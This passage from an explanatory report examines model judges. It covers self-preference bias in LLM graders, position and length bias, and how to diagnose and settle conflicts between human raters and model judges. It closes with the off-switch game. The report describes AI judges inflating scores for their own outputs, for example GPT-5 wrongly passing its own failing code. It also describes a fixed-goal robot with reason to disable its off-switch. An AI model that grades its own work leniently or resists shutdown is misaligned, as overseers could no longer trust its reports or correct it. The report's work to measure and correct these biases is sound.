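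The control also changed which judges looked worst. On a coding test, Qwen2.5 72B went from having one of the lowest measured biases to having the highest, so a developer who chose a judge by the uncorrected figures could pick the wrong one. Most of the judges were small or old by current standards, and the larger ones tended to show more self-preference. For open-ended tasks, a panel of other models decided which answer was better, so those results depend on the panel's accuracy.

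A developer still has to worry about errors that self-preference doesn't cause. In the worked example, the judge would choose a bad answer 35% of the time whoever wrote it, and that answer could end up in the training data. Replacing the judge with another model of the same ability would remove only the 5 percentage points of error that come from self-preference. To reduce the remaining 35 points, the developer needs a better judge or a way to check the answers.

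### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether self-preference persists when the judge only has to decide whether an output meets an objective criterion. They had 12 models judge one another's outputs. One experiment used programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Judges had to decide whether a piece of code passed a particular test, and the correct verdict came from running the code.

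For each judge, the researchers took the tests that its own code had failed and calculated how often it wrongly marked them as passed. They divided this by the average rate for code from unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38.0%, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models, which gives a ratio of about 20. The other judges had much lower ratios, as these examples show:

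| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1.3 |

A ratio can be large simply because the judge rarely makes mistakes about other models. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of everyone else's, its ratio would also be 20, but the difference would be less than 2 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio than GPT-oss-120B but a larger difference, because it passes most failing code whoever wrote it. GPT-5's self-preference is large on either measure, but it had less practical effect on this test because GPT-5's code failed only 337 of 5,685 tests.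 Its wrongly passed failures therefore made up 2.3% of all tests.

On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it is based on 7 mistakes in judging 32 failures and is statistically compatible with no self-preference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.54, with a majority vote of five models as the reference. Relative to that vote, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, after adjusting for its general leniency.

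The difficulty of the tests doesn't explain the whole effect. GPT-5's coding failures might be harder to spot than those of weaker models, so Pombal and colleagues compared only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8), 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. The estimates are imprecise, but all are well above 1.

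Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. A model may make a mistake in its code because it misunderstands the problem, then miss the mistake when it reads the code for the same reason. Whether or not that counts as favouring its own work, a self-curating system would have trouble catching the errors it tends to make.

These results are compatible with those of Roytburg and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent self-preference disappears under a control, but a substantial part remains in some strong judges. GPT-5 is stronger than the judges they tested. Neither 10% of the measured effect nor a ratio of 20 is a safe estimate for a new model, so developers have to run the comparison on their own judge and task.

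### Ranking the same medical answer

The medical study has no reference answers, so Ansari and colleagues compared the ranks that different judges gave the same answer. They subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote the answer from the average rank given by the seven other judges. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its author ranked it second, the result is +2.

Across all questions, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured themselves, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Judging by the published figures, Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7.

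A small gap between how a model ranks its own answers and how other judges rank them doesn't always mean the model is impartial. Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but they already ranked those answers at about 2.0, so Opus could have raised them by only about one place. Raw scores can also mislead, because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and give everyone else's even lower ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competitors.

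Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' judgments, so a model could sometimes be right to disagree with the other seven. But at least some of the models ranked their own answers too high, because the places in any ranking of eight answers average 4.5, and the models gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4. When the models ranked consultations with a simulated patient, they favored their own by less, 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation.

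### Familiar wording

One proposed cause is that models favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that they predict well and might easily have written themselves. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' choices with people's on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

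The researchers could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, but they measured it for a group of open models. Most of these models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and the preference was about as strong for answers they had not written as for their own. On this account, a model favours its own answers only because they are usually more predictable to it.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern between related models. Judges from four model families (groups of models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen) compared answers from all four. They gave text from their own family about twice the probability, per word or word fragment, that they gave text from the others. Accounting for this in a statistical model reduced the coefficient for sharing a family by 61%. The researchers don't treat the 61% as the share of the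 effect caused by predictability, since something else could make text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average, but most of this reflected the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. After accounting for both, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the remaining difference was 0.003 on a seven-point scale.

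Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity as the cause, because a model's own pattern of choices should be the most familiar to it. But we would expect the same result if familiar wording were the cause, since every selection used the same sentences. Although the average was near zero, the researchers found that judges differed considerably in how they treated their own selections.

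Pombal and colleagues provide stronger evidence that perplexity does not fully explain self-preference. In the quarter of code with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the average self-preference ratio was still 1.48 across nine open models. GPT-5 was not included in this analysis.

### Recognising its own work

A model might instead favour an output because it recognises it as its own. Panickssery and colleagues, as described by Chae and colleagues, found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On the coding problems, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. These results don't separate the effect of recognition from that of familiarity, because a judge may be more likely to recognise text that is typical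 of it.

Experiments with labels are more direct, because researchers can change the label without changing the output. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points out of 7 compared with the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as theirs and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label "your own" raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility.

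Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer. Average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because a model doesn't always connect its product name with itself, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous. Judges don't need a label to favour their own answers, since most of the effect appeared without one.

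### Preference for related models

Judges can also favour models from their own family. A strong family gets many votes from every judge, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have given Qwen a preference of 16 points and Yi almost none, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

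No judge in that experiment scored its own text, so self-recognition cannot explain the result. Models also don't always favour their own outputs most. In the coding test, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6.0 for its own failures and 9.0 for those of GPT-5, a model from the same developer.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated both kinds of preference using human scores of 5,364 outputs from nine models. In simplified form, they assumed that:

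judge's score = leniency + b × human score + self-bonus + family bonus

The self-bonus applies only to the judge's own outputs, and the family bonus only to those of other models in its family. The number b measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive self-bonus, while Llama 3 8B had a negative one. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, but they were about as large as the 0.02 gap between the overall scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, enough to change which of the two ranked higher.

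The cause of the preference affects how much harm it does in a self-curating system. In the self-rewarding method described earlier, the model judges four candidate answers, all of which it wrote. If it added the same bonus to each, their order would not change. But if the bonus increased with familiarity, the model would tend to choose its most predictable answer and train on it, and a judge and writer that share the same context could shift in the same direction. An equal bonus causes trouble when an agent stores every attempt that scores above a fixed mark, because more bad attempts will pass. It can also change the ranking when the candidates include answers from people or other models.

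### Order and length

A model judge may choose the wrong output for reasons other than self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) lists two other well-known biases, towards answers in a particular position and towards longer answers. Awuni and colleagues had their judges compare every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and the judges changed their choice of winner on 55.4% of pairs.

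The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its choices when the order of the answers was swapped, a higher rate than simple inconsistency can produce. A judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, will contradict itself on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is at most half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q will contradict itself on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which is at least half. Such a judge would reach 78.8% by picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

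The evidence on length is harder to interpret because longer answers may contain more useful information. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that model judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once they accounted for human scores. Either the longer answers were better or people and models favored length equally, and a comparison with human ratings cannot distinguish the two.

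### Hiding authorship and swapping the order

Hiding the author's identity is easy, and the label experiments are a good reason to do it, especially when a model revises its own draft, because the prompt often labels the draft as the model's own. But the medical judges favoured their own answers by 1.22 places even with all names hidden, so a developer should not expect hiding names to remove most of the preference.

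Swapping the order of the answers addresses a different problem, the judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its position. The developer asks for each comparison twice, once in each order, and accepts a winner only if the judge picks the same answer both times. A judge that always chooses the first answer then produces only ties. With the judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, this method would double the computation and leave more than half of all comparisons without a winner.

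The ties can also make family preference look smaller than it is. Among the pairs on which judges were consistent, the average advantage for the judge's own family was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 across all pairs. Swapping the order therefore does not eliminate self-preference, although the larger figure is not a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs came disproportionately from some judges.

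Asking the judge to reason before it answers does not reliably reduce self-preference either. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in some models and increased it in others, particularly the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet reasoned for longer.

### Judges from several families

A panel of judges limits the influence of any one model's preferences. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families, including GPT-5. On the coding problems, the ratio for GPT-5's failures fell from 20.2 to 4.2. It stayed above 1 partly because judges make some of the same mistakes. When every model's code failed a test, the five judges wrongly passed the same code more often than chance would predict.

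Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't establish their claim that the accuracy of the judges matters more than the number of model families in reducing self-preference. They predict the average of the individual judges' ratios, not the ratio of the panel's majority vote. They also find that more accurate judges have higher ratios, which may be because these judges make so few mistakes about other models.

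The mix of model families on a judging panel affects which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with a judge from the same family as one of the two candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons. The simplest precaution is to avoid a panel dominated by judges from the same family as the model that wrote the output. Weighting judges differently is another option, but it requires a rule for setting the weights.

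### Single criteria and corrected scores

A model seems to favour its own outputs less when asked whether an output meets a specific criterion than when asked which of two outputs is better. Pombal and colleagues found a clear difference on IFEval, though they tested only open models. They suggest that a judge can more easily recognise and favour its own answer when it sees that answer next to another model's. Giving each output a single overall score led to about as little self-preference as using criteria. Checking one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than checking them all together.

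Giving a model criteria does not guarantee that it will score its own outputs fairly, since GPT-5's ratio of 20 came from yes-or-no questions with objectively correct answers. Self-preference may be stronger when the criteria are vague. On HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for most others, although the size of the difference is very uncertain. When a program can check a criterion, using the program instead of the model avoids self-preference.

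Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting a judge's self-bonus from its scores when a developer has enough human scores to estimate it. This can make a comparison between models fairer if people and the judge don't share another bias, such as a preference for long answers. It does much less for a model choosing among its own answers, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged. The estimate also applies only to outputs like those used to produce it, so a developer who trains a new version of the model needs to recheck the correction.

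## Finding out why the person and the model disagree

A rater may have clicked the wrong button, or the model may have relied on a false claim. There may also be nothing to fix, because two careful people would have disagreed as well. The two verdicts alone don't reveal the cause of a conflict, but a developer can test for the likeliest ones cheaply:

| Cause | Cheapest test | Result that points to this cause |
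|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ask the same judge again later, with the answers in the opposite order | The judge reverses, with no pattern across items |
| Missing knowledge | Check the disputed fact, or ask an expert | One verdict depends on a false claim |
| Surface bias | Change an answer's length or layout but not its content | The verdict changes too |
| Unclear instruction | Clarify the instruction and have several raters judge again | The raters converge |
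| Difference in taste or values | Compare several raters who have the same clear instruction | They stay split, and each repeats their own choice |
| Changed criteria | Have the rater regrade some early items | The rater reverses early verdicts in a consistent direction |

Causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

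### One pair through the tests

The earlier example had two answers to a question about why bread won't rise. Suppose the short answer gives dead yeast as the cause and explains how to test the yeast in warm water, while the long one gives the same advice and adds five other causes. The rater prefers the short answer, and the model prefers the long one.

The developer first repeats the comparison with each judge, swapping the order of the two options and hiding the earlier verdicts. If the model changed its choice, the developer would treat its judgment as a tie. If the rater changed theirs, the developer would ask why and discard the first rating if it was a mistake. Here each judge makes the same choice as before.

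The developer next checks the facts and finds that both answers are correct. If the long answer had recommended mixing the yeast with boiling water, which kills it, the developer would have sided with the rater and stopped. The developer then pads the short answer with repetition and asks the model to compare it with the original. The model prefers the original, so it probably chose the long answer for the extra causes. If it had preferred the padded version, the developer would have discounted its judgment as length bias. The rater also regrades ten pairs from the first day and changes none of the verdicts, so the rater's criteria probably haven't changed.

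Finally, four more raters judge the pair, and the five split 3–2 in favour of the short answer. Some imagined a beginner who needs one thing to try, and others imagined a baker who has already tried the obvious things. The developer updates the instruction to say that users are usually beginners, but the raters split 3–2 again. The developer marks the pair as unresolved and keeps the votes and the reasons.

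### Slips and stable opinions

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how many of the differences between people's labels remain after review. Four people judged 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They gave every label they considered valid, with a reason for each. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached.

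On review, the raters upheld 88.6% of their own choices, but on 188 of the 500 items at least one person rejected a choice they had made. The items had an average of 1.76 different labels each before the review, and 1.50 after the researchers removed labels that no one who had chosen them still defended. About two thirds of the labels beyond one per item therefore survived. These rates don't apply to ordinary data, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Some people may also have changed their minds because someone else's reason persuaded them, not because their first choice was a mistake.

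Few teams check whether a rater gives the same answer twice. A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language-processing studies rarely report how well raters agree with themselves, and very few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) measured it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. Different raters agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa) of only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When raters are consistent but disagree with one another, they probably understand the scale differently, so telling them to concentrate won't help.

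Swapping the order of the answers matters more for models, which often favour an answer because of its position. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no such bias in people choosing between two answers. It did find more disagreement among raters who went back and forth between the answers at least twice, so a log of what raters read could help identify close calls.

### Scores and choices

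The two judges may conflict because the developer asked them different questions. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers. They did this with people and with GPT-3.5, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the preferred one. The two formats gave different results on about 60% of pairs, but most of those mismatches involved a tie:

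| Result of comparing the two formats | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Outright reversals are therefore much rarer than the 60% figure suggests. They are still common among pairs that had a winner in both formats, at 34% for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Different people gave the scores and the choices, so some of the human reversals reflect differences between people. GPT-3.5 did both tasks, which makes its reversals better evidence that the format itself matters.

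A developer should give the person and the model the same material in the same format before looking for a deeper cause. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), every model agreed with people more when it read a court's opinion and the dissent together, as the people had. In most conflicts on one set of questions, the model answered "uncertain" rather than taking the opposite view. It makes sense to count these cases separately, since uncertain answers need a different remedy from confident errors.

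### Using conflicts to find wrong labels

When a model is confident that a human label is wrong, the label deserves a check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio in this way, using a method called confident learning. A classifier gives each item a probability for every possible label, without having trained on that item's own label. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how many labels in the dataset are wrong. It then flags that many items, starting with those that have the lowest margin:

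margin = probability of the human label − probability of the likeliest other label

Five online workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the largest datasets. They decided whether the item matched the original human label, the model's label, both or neither. The researchers counted the original label as an error unless at least three workers upheld it. By this standard, an average of 51% of the flagged labels were errors, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips.

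An error by this definition doesn't mean that the model was right. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the workers' verdicts on the 5,440 flagged images were:

| Majority verdict | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human label correct | 2,524 | 46% |
| Model's label correct | 1,428 | 26% |
| Both labels apply | 597 | 11% |
| Neither label applies | 293 | 5% |
| No majority | 598 | 11% |

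If a developer had replaced every flagged label with the model's, more labels would have gone from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For film reviews, the researchers counted 55% of the flagged labels as errors, made up of 13% where a majority backed the model's label and 42% where no label won a majority.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea with language models. Four models, each with four differently worded prompts, judged whether 640 texts were consistent with their sources. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities. Two of the researchers then rejudged every text where the models conflicted with the original label, without seeing either verdict. The original label was wrong in 28% to 62% of these conflicts, depending on the dataset. When the models' average confidence exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong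 more than two thirds of the time.

A single expert would not have settled these cases reliably. The two researchers agreed on only 75.7% of items at first, and on 93.2% after discussion. Because they reviewed only the conflicts, they would have missed any error that the models shared with the original raters.

### Asking a second model

A judge from another model family costs little to run and is good at finding close calls. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and two model judges graded answers to riddles from different cultures. When the two models disagreed about whether an answer was right, people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the models agreed.

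Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that they are right, because the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Each also rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of straightforwardly correct answers. If both models reject an unusual answer that a person accepts, they may be making the same mistake. A third model might make it too, so the developer needs to check the answer directly.

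### Comparing raters with one another

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated the text classification from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled every text independently. The researchers then compared the models with one person at a time and checked whether the other two people had agreed. In the seven studies with the more reliable human labels, the models matched that person on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, and on 66% when they split. Much of the apparent model error was therefore on texts that people also disagreed about.

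If the raters are unanimous, the cause is more likely to be the model or the information it was given. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97, so differences between raters could hardly explain why the model judges disagreed with them. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) separated conflicts with a unanimous panel from conflicts with a majority, then examined them by hand. The model judge tended to approve an agent's reasoning if the agent's final decision followed the rules of the game, even when that decision contradicted the agent's stated beliefs. Unanimous raters can still share a blind spot, so the developer should look for a reason like this one before concluding that the model is wrong.

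### Unclear instructions

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether a better instruction reduces disagreement. They took a task on which they had agreed poorly, added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and labelled the same 100 texts again. Their agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

The raters had written the new rules themselves and seen the texts before, so this gain may be larger than ordinary raters would achieve. But most of the recent models also agreed with them more, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64, so the wording probably helped. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. If a clarification raises agreement among the raters but not between the raters and the model, the model may be unable to follow it.

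### Taste and values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, provide the most detailed breakdown of why people disagree about chatbot answers. They examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, sometimes more than one per pair:

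| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Factual and other errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements, so a developer who treats every minority vote as a mistake will usually be wrong. The exact shares are less certain because the samples were small, and three of the researchers who assigned causes to the same 50 pairs from each dataset agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. They also inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, who may have had other reasons. The shares may differ for disagreements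 between people and models, since all of these were between people.

Length is particularly hard to classify, because a preference for long answers can be a bias in one judge and a reasonable taste in another. Comparing average lengths doesn't resolve this. Bansal and colleagues found that preferred and rejected answers had almost the same average length, for both people and GPT-3.5, but the same result would appear if half the raters liked detail and the other half disliked it. A better test is whether a judge prefers an answer after it has been padded, since few people want extra words that add nothing.

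The developer can separate taste from chance by checking whether the same raters keep taking the same side. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) did this statistically. In its case study, disagreement came largely from stable tendencies of individual raters and from pairs of raters who consistently agreed or differed, and less from ambiguous items. When raters differ in stable ways, the choice of raters affects the verdict. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that different pools of raters often disagree about individual items, even when the difference doesn't show up in a ranking of a few models.

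### Criteria that change during rating

Raters may also change their standards as they read. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where they watched nine software practitioners grade a model's attempts to extract the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

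Consistent grades can hide a change in a rater's criteria. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Regrading a few early items would probably have missed this, so the developer should also ask whether the rater still agrees with the rule. The study is too small to show how often criteria change in large rating projects, where raters usually work from fixed instructions.

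When a rater changes a criterion, the change may be an improvement or an overreaction to the particular outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question about experts and lay users who added criteria for formatting and readability after reading a model's outputs. The developer could try the new criterion on outputs from a different model. If the rater still wants it for those outputs, the developer should adopt it and have the earlier items regraded. Without regrading, the dataset will contain two standards, and the model judge will appear to be wrong on items graded by the standard it wasn't given.

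### When to leave a conflict unresolved

A conflict should stay unresolved when both judges repeat their verdicts, no fact settles the matter and raters remain split under a clear instruction. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" for such cases, because "disagreement" implies that only one of the views can be right. The developer should record each judge's verdict, their reasons and the version of the instruction they used. Items that nobody has had the time or expertise to check need a separate mark, because an expert might still settle them.

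A majority vote would discard this information because a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote would produce the same label, and a model trained on that label couldn't tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models preferred one answer about as strongly on split pairs as on pairs where people agreed, so a narrow margin between two reward scores doesn't reliably identify a split. A model judge also named a winner about as often on split pairs as on agreed ones in MultiPref (73.8% and 73.1%), though somewhat less often on split pairs in HelpSteer2.

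These one-sided verdicts can penalise a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 chatbot-test prompts that they predicted would divide people most. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the test's model judge always preferred the complying answer. In six other cases, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge ruled against it in five. Training on those verdicts would discourage refusals and clarifying questions that many people wanted.

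Unresolved items can still contribute to a measurement. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, counting every ambiguous item first as a failure and then as a success. If raters clearly approve 60 of 100 answers, clearly reject 25 and remain split on 15, the approval rate is between 60% and 75%. Settling the 15 by majority vote would give a single figure within that range and hide how much it depends on who was rating. The researchers advise marking an item as ambiguous whenever a second reading is defensible, because an unnecessary mark only widens the range, while a missing one can make it too narrow.

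## Choosing a rule for who wins

After a developer has discarded slips and clarified the instructions, the rater and the model will still disagree about some outputs. A system that scores thousands of outputs a day needs a standing rule for these cases, because investigating each one is impractical. The rule could always favor the rater, or it could follow whichever judge is more accurate. It could also depend on the kind of question, using evidence to settle factual disagreements and letting people decide questions of value.

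Suppose a driver asks a chatbot whether to repair an old car or replace it. The rater prefers an answer that recommends the repair, but the model rates one that recommends a newer car higher. The rater may know how a car loan strains a tight budget, and the model may have learned that this car's gearbox often fails soon after this repair. There is a good argument for each rule, but the rules would handle this pair differently.

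### The person has the last word

People are the authority on what they want. A rater who would rather keep an old car than take on debt is expressing a preference, which a better-informed judge cannot correct as it could a prediction.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about instructions in *Our approach to the model spec*. The company wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of its own rules and the instructions of developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. It does not want them to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. The same worry applies when a model judge overrules raters' labels on a matter of taste, because the judge applies preferences it acquired in training, and the next model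 passes them on to users who never chose them.

Another argument is that human ratings are often the only evidence that a model judge has gone wrong. If the model's label is used in every conflict, the final labels are the ones the model would have given alone. The developer can still count the conflicts, but the next model will learn the judge's mistakes. On this view, a model judge should overrule people only on items that people can check, and only after it has proved reliable on them.

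The rule is weaker when the rater stands in for someone else. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a scheme in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work. A rater in such a scheme has only the authority a developer delegates. Raters know their own tastes, but they can be wrong about gearboxes and about what the driver with the old car would want.

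### The more accurate judge wins

A model trained on human ratings learns the raters' mistakes along with their preferences. If another judge makes fewer mistakes, following the raters out of respect for human authority produces a worse model, which may serve those same people badly.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a model with a search engine check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority of the raters on each sentence 80.6%, and the model 87.7%. Letting the human majority win every conflict would have produced about 136 more wrong labels than using the model alone.

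The argument matters more as models improve. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap between a system's abilities and its overseer's widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore plan to use AI in oversight rather than rely on people alone.

To apply this rule, a developer needs reference answers to determine which judge is more accurate. In the study by Jain and colleagues, high-quality human raters supplied these answers, while the ordinary raters had passed a screen for general competence but not for fact-checking. Measured against the careful raters' answers, the model was more accurate than the hurried, non-specialist raters. That is a good reason to let it overrule the ordinary raters, but it doesn't show that the model could overrule the careful ones.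 Accuracy on checkable sentences also doesn't show how well a model judges advice that nobody can check.

### Authority depends on the question

The car question has several parts. Records of past repairs can show how often the gearbox fails. The driver should decide whether to accept some risk of a breakdown to avoid debt. If an answer suggests driving for another month on failing brakes, an objection from either judge should be enough to keep it out of the training data.

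The argument for this division of authority is that each judge wins where it has something the other lacks. Yang and colleagues describe a similar division in systems that learn with little human supervision. People still provide the objectives, safety constraints and independent audits, while tests and other checks score most individual outputs.

OpenAI's guidance shows how a model can contribute to a question of values without deciding it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has made. Similarly, a model judge could note that the repair is likely to fail and let the rater choose between the two answers.

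One preference label usually covers accuracy, taste and safety at once. Zhang and colleagues found errors in only a minority of the disagreements between raters, so evidence alone would probably leave most conflicts open. Whoever sorts the questions into these categories also has much of the power to decide them. If a model classifies "Is this answer too long?" as a factual question, it can overrule the raters on a matter of taste. The developer can limit this by asking for a separate verdict on each category and having people write the definitions.

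### The off-switch game

Game theory can test when a system should defer to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot, meaning any AI system, would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. The researchers instead gave their robot the goal of serving the person and made it uncertain about what the person valued.

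The robot can take an action whose value to the person is U, which may be negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action or switches the robot off. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting gives the benefit of every good action and avoids every bad one. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even when it is highly confident that the action is good.

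The game can represent a decision about training data. Say that a good output is worth +10 to a system, a bad one costs 10, and leaving it out is worth 0. The model judge estimates a 60% chance that an output is good. If the system keeps the output without asking anyone, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks a rater who is never wrong, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advantage shrinks when the rater makes mistakes, and it can disappear:

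| Model's estimate that the output is good | Cost of a bad output | Rater's error rate | Value of keeping without asking | Value of following the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| 60% | 10 | 45% | 2 | 1.5 |
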